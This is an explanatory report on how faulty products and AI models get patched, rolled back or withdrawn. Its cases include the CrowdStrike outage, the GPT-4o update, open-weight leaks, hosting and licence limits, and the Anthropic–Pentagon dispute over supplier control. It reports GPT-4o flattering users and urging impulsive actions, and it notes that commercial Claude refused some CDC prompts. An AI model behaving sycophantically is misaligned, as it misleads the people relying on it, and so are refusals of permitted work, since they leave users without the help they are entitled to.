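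How well a repair works can matter more than how quickly it arrives or how many units it reaches. If every unit gets a patch after one day, but the patch stops only half of the faults, the total is 100 + 364 × 50 = 18,300 faults. That is more than five times as many as with the slower repair that works but misses some units.

The example assumes that every unit is equally likely to cause a fault, which is rarely true of real products. Some cars miss a recall because they are hardly ever driven, and these cause less than a proportional share of the harm.

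### How far the comparison with AI goes

Much like Waymo, the developer of a hosted model can get a patch to every user but still has to find out whether the patch worked. If it lets customers stay on older versions, it has to correct each of those too, or they will remain in use with the fault.

An installed copy is more like a car that has to be taken to a dealer, because the repair depends on the customer acting. Unless customers resell their copies, the developer at least knows whom to contact, as carmakers do with new cars.

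Open-weight models are more like tyres and child seats, but harder to trace. A tyre company knows how many tyres it made, but nobody knows how many copies of an open-weight model exist, so nobody can calculate a completion rate. Someone who downloads a corrected model may also still have the faulty file, whereas replacing a car's brakes removes the old ones.

The number of copies would be a poor measure of the danger. A car carries a few people at a time, but one copy of a model on a company's servers may answer millions of questions a day while thousands of others sit unused. A developer with limited time would do better to persuade the few busiest operators to install a patch than to try to reach everyone who downloaded the model.

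Hardly anyone wants to keep faulty brakes, and most owners who miss a recall have moved house, forgotten about it or put it off. But if an AI model's fault is that it helps people break into computers, the people most likely to misuse it have a good reason to refuse the patch. In the illustration, the total would rise from 3,250 to about 19,700 if the 5% of units that never got the repair were ten times as likely as the others to cause harm.

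## Can an update do harm, and who checks it?

A patch can fail to fix a product, or make it worse. It can also correct one fault while adding another, as when Anthropic's 2026 repair of Fable 5's safeguards added false alarms. When a supplier can update every copy at once, a bad update can break them all. Test results from before an update may no longer apply.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

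CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes the Falcon sensor, a program that monitors customers' computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the core of Windows, so a fault in that part can crash the whole computer.

In 2024 CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. It released new versions in stages, first on its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out smaller files that specified what suspicious behaviour the sensor should look for. It released these quickly and without stages, and customers could not choose to delay them.

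At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update file, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses that run critical services, including airlines.

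Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the ones that had crashed. GeekWire reported that the remedy was to start each machine in safe mode, a basic form of Windows, and delete the file. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help and, according to SecurityWeek, released a repair tool that ran from a USB stick. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99% of the usual number of sensors were online.

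CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule that had 21 fields, while the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Every earlier rule of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor didn't need to read a value for it. One of the July rules required a particular value there, which made the sensor read past the end of its list and crash Windows.

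CrowdStrike had stress-tested the new rule type in March and then issued four rules without trouble. Its automatic checker passed the July file because the checker also expected 21 values. Microsoft's certification programme had tested the sensor too, but only with the files that existed at the time. A certified program can therefore fail because of a file issued after certification.

The company corrected the mismatch and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It also began releasing the smaller files in stages, let customers choose when and where to install them, and hired two outside firms to review its code.

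### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's failure involved a model it hosted itself, so the company had no customers' machines to repair. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and it had finished by the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

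According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began rolling the model back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back before paying users.

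OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together caused the problem. During part of its training, a model writes answers, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened the main score that had limited flattery.

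OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because a small group of users had tried it and seemed to like it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for a company to release a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted.

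OpenAI has since promised to block a release over such problems, even when the measurements look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a new version early, and announce even subtle changes. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

The rollback reached every user without requiring them to do anything, which CrowdStrike could not manage. But people had been using the faulty version for days rather than minutes, and restoring the old model could not undo any decisions they had already made on the faulty version's advice.

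### Ways to limit a bad update

In a staged rollout, the supplier gives an update to a small share of users and looks for problems before giving it to more. This would probably have limited the CrowdStrike failure to a small number of machines, because the crashes were immediate and obvious. It works less well for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI tried that update on a small group first, but the trial mostly measured whether people liked the answers, and many people like flattery.

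The supplier's control over the other safeguards also depends on where the system runs.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Installed copy | Sold product with an update channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | The host decides which users get the update first | The customer can try the update on a few machines | The maker can update a few products and watch for faults |
| Rollback | The host can restore the old version for everyone | The customer can reinstall the old version if it has kept a copy | The product must still work well enough to go back |
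| Fixed version | Available for as long as the host keeps it running | Available until the customer decides to change | Available only if the owner can refuse updates |
| Notice to users | Up to the host, unless a contract or law requires it | Usual, because the customer has to install the update | Up to the maker, unless a contract or law requires it |

Falcon was installed on customers' own machines, but customers could not refuse or delay the smaller files. Even customers that had deliberately stayed on an older version of the sensor could receive the faulty file. An installed copy gives its user the protections in the table only if the user controls every way the supplier can change it.

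An update is also harder to roll back on customers' machines because other software may have changed since it was installed. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a technology industry group, warned that people who return to an older operating system may lose access to apps and services, and the remaining apps may crash more often. Its members have an interest in not supporting old versions, but the problem is real. Rolling back also restores any security flaws the update had fixed.

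For a hosted model, the host can avoid most of this by keeping the old version ready on its servers. It could also let users choose when to move to a new one, although OpenAI did not include that option among the changes it announced after the GPT-4o failure.

### Approving a change before anyone makes it

OpenAI decided for itself whether its update was ready, but makers of medical devices in the United States generally need new authorisation from the FDA for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for makers of AI software, who may want to retrain it whenever they have better data.

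Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can approve planned changes in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for AI software have three parts, which the FDA kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025:

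1. The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes and the performance the maker expects from them.
2. The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install the update. It also states in advance what results the new version must achieve.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

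One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors intensive care patients' signals, such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original software detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most two percentage points. The maker may install the retrained version if tests show significantly fewer false alarms and a detection rate reliably above 88%. The maker then updates the labelling and tells users.

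Suppose the retrained model can also predict an emergency before it begins. This could be very useful to a hospital, but the maker can't add prediction to the device's approved uses without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing it. A maker will probably need to apply again too if it makes a planned change but can't follow the protocol. If it goes ahead anyway, it will generally be breaking the law, and the FDA may have the devices seized.

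In the monitoring example, the maker has to compare the new software with the original version, not with the version it replaces. Otherwise, five updates could each lose two percentage points and still pass, and the software would end up detecting only 80% of emergencies.

The guidance also suggests questions for the maker to answer in its protocol. These include whether users may refuse an update, when the maker would roll one back, and whether it will run old patient data through the new model and report any important differences, which could reveal earlier misdiagnoses.

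A plan of this kind is easier to write for an alarm than for a chatbot, because an alarm has a single function and its maker can count how often it fails. People use ChatGPT for many things, from homework to personal advice, and a plan written in early 2025 might well have left out sycophancy, as OpenAI's own tests did.

### Auditing how carmakers update software

UN Regulation 156, which came into force in January 2021, requires carmakers to show that they have a sound process for all their software updates. It has applied to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, according to *UNECE R156*, a guide by the software company itemis.

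*UN Regulation No. 156* (available in English from Glama) requires a manufacturer to have a software update management system, which is a set of procedures for preparing, checking, delivering and recording updates. A government approval authority assesses the system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The authority can check the manufacturer again at any time and withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements.

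Before issuing an update, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles that need it, confirm that it suits their last known hardware and software, and consider whether the old test results still cover the changed vehicle. If a modification affects the technical performance of the approved type, the manufacturer must notify the authority, which may accept the modification or require a new test report. The authority relies on the manufacturer to recognise which updates require notification, though it can inspect the records afterwards.

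Those records include a register of the relevant software before and after each update. An inspector must also be able to read a car's software identification through a standard socket. This should make it easier to find out what software a crashed car was running, which was difficult in NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot remedy.

Before an over-the-air update, the manufacturer must be able to tell the user what the update is for, what it will change and how long it will take, and afterwards whether it succeeded. If an update fails or stops partway, the car must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state. But the regulation does not require a way to reverse an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive worse. It also does not require a staged rollout, which could reveal the problem before the update reached every car.

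Approval of a new type of vehicle also does not settle what a manufacturer may do to cars already on the road. Zastrow (2021), a regulatory expert at the carmaker Stellantis, pointed out in the presentation *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System* that national laws still had to allow updates affecting approved features of registered cars.

### Is faster patching always safer?

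Fast updates are most justified when people are already being hurt or attackers are already using a flaw. CrowdStrike built its fast update channel because new methods of attack can appear at any time, and a review that takes weeks leaves everyone exposed in the meantime.

The previous section's imaginary company, with a million units in use and 100 faults a day, can illustrate how much harm a delay can do. Suppose a bad update breaks every unit that receives it, each broken unit counts as one fault, and the company's check always detects a bad update.

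If the company tries the update on 1% of the units for a day, the other 990,000 units have 99 faults while they wait. But if the update is bad, the trial keeps those 990,000 units from breaking. The trial is therefore worthwhile if more than about one update in 10,000 is bad. The table also covers a shorter trial, a ten-day review before anyone gets the update, and an urgent fault that does harm 100 times as often.

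| Check before full release | Ordinary fault: harm while waiting | Worthwhile if bad updates exceed about | Urgent fault: harm while waiting | Worthwhile if bad updates exceed about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour trial on 1% of units | 4 | 1 in 240,000 | 410 | 1 in 2,400 |
| One-day trial on 1% of units | 99 | 1 in 10,000 | 9,900 | 1 in 100 |
| Ten-day review of every update | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

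A short trial is worth the wait even for most urgent repairs, but a long review of an urgent repair makes sense only if bad updates are common. These conclusions assume that checks always work, which makes waiting look more useful than it is. An hour would have been long enough to notice computers crashing, but OpenAI's trial did not reveal the sycophancy.

The CrowdStrike and OpenAI updates that went wrong were routine changes, not urgent repairs. CrowdStrike's file was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, and OpenAI's update was meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Delaying CrowdStrike's file by a few hours, or OpenAI's update by a few weeks, would probably have harmed their customers little. Emergency fixes need to go out quickly, but that is a poor reason to send routine changes through the same channel with the same lack of checks.

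Regulators can also make urgent repairs compulsory while still requiring approval for the updated product. The European Commission's *Mandatory security software updates* lists vulnerable tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours. For each model, it gives the software version to install, the type approval that applies after the update, and a deadline. But retesting a tachograph is much simpler than retesting a general-purpose AI model, so this approach might be slower for AI.

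A supplier can often reduce the danger while it checks a permanent repair. OpenAI did this for GPT-4o by changing the system prompt within hours, before it had completed the rollback. If the old version has the same fault, a rollback won't help, but the supplier may be able to turn off the affected feature. Advance approval could cover such emergency measures too, since a supplier can plan how to disable a feature without knowing what will go wrong with it.

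## Can an open-weight release be corrected or withdrawn?

When OpenAI regretted its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it put the old model back for everyone in about a day. A developer that has published a model's weights can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it.

A correction also doesn't reach the models that other people have built from the faulty one. A company that fine-tuned the old version for legal work has to fine-tune the corrected version and repeat its tests. If one of Alibaba's widely adapted Qwen models has a flaw, many people may have to correct it in their own versions, and Alibaba can't warn them all because it doesn't know who they all are.

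### Attempts to withdraw a model

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. About a week later, a link to the whole model appeared on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people send pieces of a file directly to each other, so there was no central copy to delete. Users soon put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face as well.

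In a notice dated 20 March, more than two weeks after the leak, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to take down the copies for copyright infringement. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 linked projects, because Meta alleged that all or most of them infringed its rights to the same extent. The removal from GitHub could not affect the copies on BitTorrent.

In June two US senators asked Meta what it had done to track the spread of LLaMA. In their letter, published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), they argue that companies can update and control centralised models more effectively than open ones. They also mention Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA and took down shortly after release because it gave incorrect and troubling answers. The researchers could stop the public demonstration because they were running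 it themselves.

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten a test for toxic answers that the company required before release. Several people had already downloaded the model, and copies were back on GitHub and Hugging Face within about a week, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. In a statement quoted by Android Authority, the researchers said they were quickly completing the test. Missing a test doesn't make a model dangerous, but if this one had been, deleting it after a few hours would not have taken it out of circulation.

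The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for much longer. The AI company Runway created it with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* records that Stability AI asked for the model's removal as leaked intellectual property but later withdrew the request. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that a database used to train such generators contained links to images of child sexual abuse. One of the researchers, David Thiel, later called for the withdrawal of models that could still produce such images.

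Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024, days after another researcher asked why it was still available. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of models nobody was actively maintaining.

By 7 September, about nine days after Runway withdrew the model, someone had put a copy on the same site. The copy's page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, showed 3.77 million recent downloads in April 2025, and Hugging Face showed 2.36 million that November. Software probably made many of these downloads automatically, so the counts don't show how many people use the model, but Runway's withdrawal clearly didn't end its use. In a July 2025 forum thread, *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user asked for access to the deleted original, and someone recommended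 the copy in reply.

Runway deleted only its own page, and Hugging Face left the copy up. The episode therefore shows how little a developer can achieve alone, but it does not show what a hosting site could achieve by removing copies.

### How long old versions stay in use

Some evidence on how long people keep old versions comes from Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. Many people set it up so that anyone on the internet can reach it without a password. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for these exposed servers every day for a year from February 2025. They found 152,137 addresses, about 16,000 of them on the last day, and recorded each server's models and Ollama version.

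Most of their findings on updates concern the Ollama program rather than the weights. The researchers chose five security flaws that a newer version of the program had fixed. Of the addresses running a version without the fix, between 0.43% and 2.90% had upgraded by the end of the study. Another 30% to 65% had disappeared, and the rest still lacked the fix.

The share of servers running an old version can still fall quickly, even when few operators update their existing servers. The share with a flaw that could expose users' access tokens fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, mainly because old servers went offline and new ones started with newer software. For one serious flaw from 2024, the share rose slightly, from 7.9% to 9.3%, partly because new servers kept appearing with a version that predated the fix.

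Old weights also remained common. Meta had followed Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but Llama 3 still appeared on 360 of the study's 362 days. The researchers counted each server once for every day it had a given model. By that count, they found 515,420 instances of the standard Llama 3 download and 565,325 of the Llama 3.1 version labelled as having 8 billion weights.

These figures probably exaggerate how badly people maintain their models, because someone who leaves a server open to strangers is unlikely to be careful about updates. Some of the servers that disappeared may have moved to a new address and upgraded there. A model can also sit unused on a server, and Llama 3's users had no urgent safety reason to replace it. Still, the study gives developers little reason to expect that publishing a patch will be enough.

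People switch models when a new one is better or cheaper to run, so a developer's best chance of spreading a safety correction may be to include it in a model that people want anyway. This should work with ordinary users, but not with people who deliberately misuse models.

### What licences can do

Many developers attach conditions to their weights. Open Responsible AI Licences (OpenRAIL) let people use, change and share a model but forbid a list of harmful uses. The licences for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma similarly restrict defamation and harassment, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025).

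The Open RAIL licence that came with Stable Diffusion reserves the developer's right to restrict, remotely or otherwise, use that breaks the licence. It also requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. These terms give the developer some formal power to revoke access and get patches installed, but a file of weights has no connection through which the developer could restrict use, and the developer is unlikely to find out who has ignored an update. It is also unclear whether a successor with a new name counts as the latest version of the same model.

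Under the Llama licences, Meta may end its agreement with anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the model and stop using it. This power does not extend to recalling a faulty model, so if Meta discovered a dangerous flaw in Llama, a hospital that had kept to the terms could go on running it without breaking the licence.

There is little sign that developers enforce these terms. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of a Reddit post from May 2026, reports that a free software project removed its Llama-based models after receiving a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf. No court appears to have ordered anyone to stop using a model under one of these licences.

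Licence conditions also tend to get lost as models are passed on. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the licences of 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. When developers built a model into an application, they replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence 35.5% of the time. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes a similar shift among derivatives of Llama, Gemma and models under Open RAIL licences.

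Many models have no such conditions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* examined 1.7 million model pages and found that fewer than 650,000 had any licence. The prominent Qwen and Mistral models have open-source licences that don't restrict what people use the models for.

*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) warns rights holders that "a restrictive license is not enforcement". A licence may still influence a large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but is much less likely to influence a fraudster, whom the developer would have to identify before enforcing the licence.

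### Safeguards that stay in the weights

The developer can't add protections to copies people already have. The protections in the published weights therefore have to withstand people who can try to remove them in private for as long as they like, perhaps with methods invented after the release.

Current safeguards don't meet this standard. People can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, as they did cheaply with Llama 2-Chat. They can also switch off any separate filter that the developer supplies, though Tse and colleagues think such filters still help prevent accidents and discourage unskilled users. The problem grows with model size, because removing the safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models.

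A more promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. According to Bengio and colleagues, this can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later. It seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. A developer could leave out much of virology, for example, but no obvious omission would stop a good programming model from finding security flaws. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it.

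Tse and colleagues say that filtering doesn't make models worse at unrelated tasks, while Bengio and colleagues warn that it may weaken useful abilities. Both may be right, since filtering out virology could leave a model good at writing contracts but of little help to a vaccine researcher.

Another method, called unlearning, trains a finished model to suppress dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide this knowledge rather than remove it, and that researchers have recovered it even from models treated with the best techniques.

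OpenAI used some of the newer protections in its open-weight gpt-oss models. It then retrained the models for harmful purposes and reported that they still didn't reach its threshold for high capability. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the protections helped, since the models might have stayed below the threshold without them. Tests can also make such protections look more durable than they are.

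Two other ideas are at an early stage. One is to train a model so that its dangerous abilities sit in a separate part, which the developer leaves out of the release. Researchers have shown this only in small models. The other is to encrypt the weights so that they run only on chips that receive an authorised key, which nobody has demonstrated with a leading model. Encryption would restore some of the developer's power to revoke access, but users would again depend on someone else's permission, and many of them choose open weights to avoid that.

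### Releasing in stages

A developer has the most control over a model before publishing its weights. The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into three risk zones. Under the framework, a developer may publish a green-zone model with ordinary precautions, while a yellow-zone model needs extra safeguards and a restricted or gradual release. The developer should not release a red-zone model before reassessing the risks.

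Tse and colleagues would put an open-weight model in a stricter zone than a hosted model with the same abilities. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, their framework has no way to undo the release and leaves the response to others, such as hosting sites.

The framework's example of a gradual release is GLM-5.3, made by its co-author Z.ai. In August 2026, citing the danger of misuse, Z.ai first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions. It planned to widen access next, including through a programming interface, and to publish the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai would keep all the powers of a host until it published the weights.

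Even a first stage of a few days might have given Microsoft time to notice that it had missed a test of WizardLM-2. A first stage would help less with a fault that appears only after months of use by many different people.

Giving the first approved users access to a hosted copy is much safer than letting them download the model. Tse and colleagues list controlled downloads for approved users among the possible intermediate steps, but LLaMA was first released that way and leaked in about a week.

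### Hosting sites and cloud companies

Most people get open-weight models from a few sites, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope. These sites can remove a model and block new uploads of it. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though not to people determined to find a copy.

Removing a model from one site restricts access less if another site accepts it. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment companies that it would ban models made to imitate real people. Users had often made pornography with such models without those people's consent. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models, and its users organised to save them. By July more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

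Hosting sites can also apply their rules unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face took down several models that imitated the Chinese president singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, so a chip company that profits when more people run open models may soon set the rules of the best-known hosting site.

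A hosting site can easily recognise an exact copy of a file it has banned, but an altered copy is harder to detect. Tse and colleagues describe ways to mark weights so that people can identify them even after changes, though someone can defeat these marks with some effort. A developer can also avoid hosting sites altogether, as the French company Mistral did when it published its first language model through a BitTorrent link. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* found that the model readily discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing.

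Cloud companies have more influence over the largest models, because most people have to use those through a host. The host can watch for abuse and install a corrected version for all its customers at once, but it doesn't have to do what the developer wants. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, began offering WizardLM-2 just before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept the model available and tested it for toxic answers itself, according to its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

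A cloud company that only rents out machines usually knows who its customers are but not what they are running, though it can still help spread a correction. In the Ollama study, ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 46.7% of the exposed servers, counting each server once for every day it was visible. Xu and colleagues suggest that these companies warn customers whose servers are exposed and change the default settings that expose them. They could also pass on a warning about a faulty model, at least to customers whose servers openly list it.

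Forcing them to act would be harder. The ten include American, Chinese, German and French companies, so no single government has authority over them all. An American proposal to make cloud companies report foreign customers who train powerful models never took effect.

### Export controls

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks after a developer has lost control of its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Once a file is free to download around the world, banning its export achieves very little. A government can do more by acting before publication, or by controlling the chips and services that people need to run the largest models.

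The American government has so far been reluctant to control the publication of model weights. Its January 2025 rule on exporting the weights of the most advanced models covered only closed models. A stricter rule would also miss most of the leading open-weight models, because they are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

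The United States could instead put pressure on the companies that make Chinese models easy to use. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Like the ban that Amodei argued against, the order would probably affect ordinary businesses much more than criminals. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* similarly argues that controls on American open models would destroy open access while doing little about misuse at home.

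China has the most direct power over its own developers' releases. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for countries to encourage open source, but also for AI to be secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. If it chose to restrict releases, it could keep the next Kimi or Qwen model off the internet, but it could not remove the current ones.

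## Who controls a copy installed in a customer's network?

A developer that licenses a private copy of its model knows who has it, while the publisher of an open-weight model usually doesn't. But the developer may still be unable to see or change what the customer does with the copy. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went to court over how much control such a supplier keeps. One court ruled for Anthropic and another ruled against it under a different law.

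### How the Pentagon ran Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, safeguards monitor for harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and users agree to a usage policy.

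Claude Gov has much weaker versions of the second and third layers. Its monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the tool cannot block a request or affect the model's behaviour. The usage policy exists only in the contract. Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

Anthropic's part in the deployment ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. After that, the company cannot access the copy, alter it or shut it down. The copy doesn't change or degrade on its own. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the replacement with prompts that imitate real tasks, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Lin took this account from declarations by Anthropic's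 staff, and the government offered no evidence against it.

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. The government later cited the refusals as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but they are weak evidence about Claude Gov, which is a different version.

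### The two forbidden uses

By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed many uses that its commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon worked under these limits for about two years. During that time it granted Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

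In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

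On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Formal designations followed within days. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the designations rested on two separate laws, so it had to challenge them in two courts.

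### What the Pentagon feared

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was also negotiating the contract, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the military had crossed one of the company's red lines. He argued that Anthropic's restrictive contract terms would give it an "operational veto", and claimed that it had also asked for a role in approving operational decisions.

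Michael later said that the claim about approving decisions referred to a December 2025 meeting. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon there that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record identified the operation as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

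Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". If the Pentagon had ignored a red line, Anthropic could have complained or sued, but only if it found out. A contractual limit can still have practical force, because a contractor that wants to keep its licence may refuse to help with a forbidden use, but it does not enable the developer to switch off a model during a battle.

The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions of the model. The government eventually told Lin that access to copies already in use was not its true concern. It feared that Anthropic would secretly alter a future version to reflect "its moral and policy judgments" and then deliver it.

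### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

The designation Lin reviewed rested on section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, which lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Congress defined the risk as the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function ..." such a system. Lin held that this covers covert acts, such as planting malicious code, but not a supplier's open refusal of a contract term.

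She also rejected the argument about future versions. The Pentagon decides when to install a new model and tests each one on the tasks it has in mind, and it had given no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability. Many other software suppliers could try to hide something in an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The remaining reason was the government's lack of trust in Anthropic, which Lin traced mainly to the company's public criticism.

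She therefore found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. It had also denied the company a chance to respond beforehand, and Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures, such as the ordinary rules for excluding contractors. Lin doubted that the Pentagon believed its own explanation. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract and written, "I think we are very close here."

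Lin set the designation aside but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, but a weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a saboteur, especially as the company had offered to help with the switch.

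### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled against it

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

The 2018 law defines risk more broadly. The risk can come from "any person", not only an adversary, and includes the possibility that this person will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. According to Bot Mutiny, which quotes the opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that a supplier can do this without a bad motive. The court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

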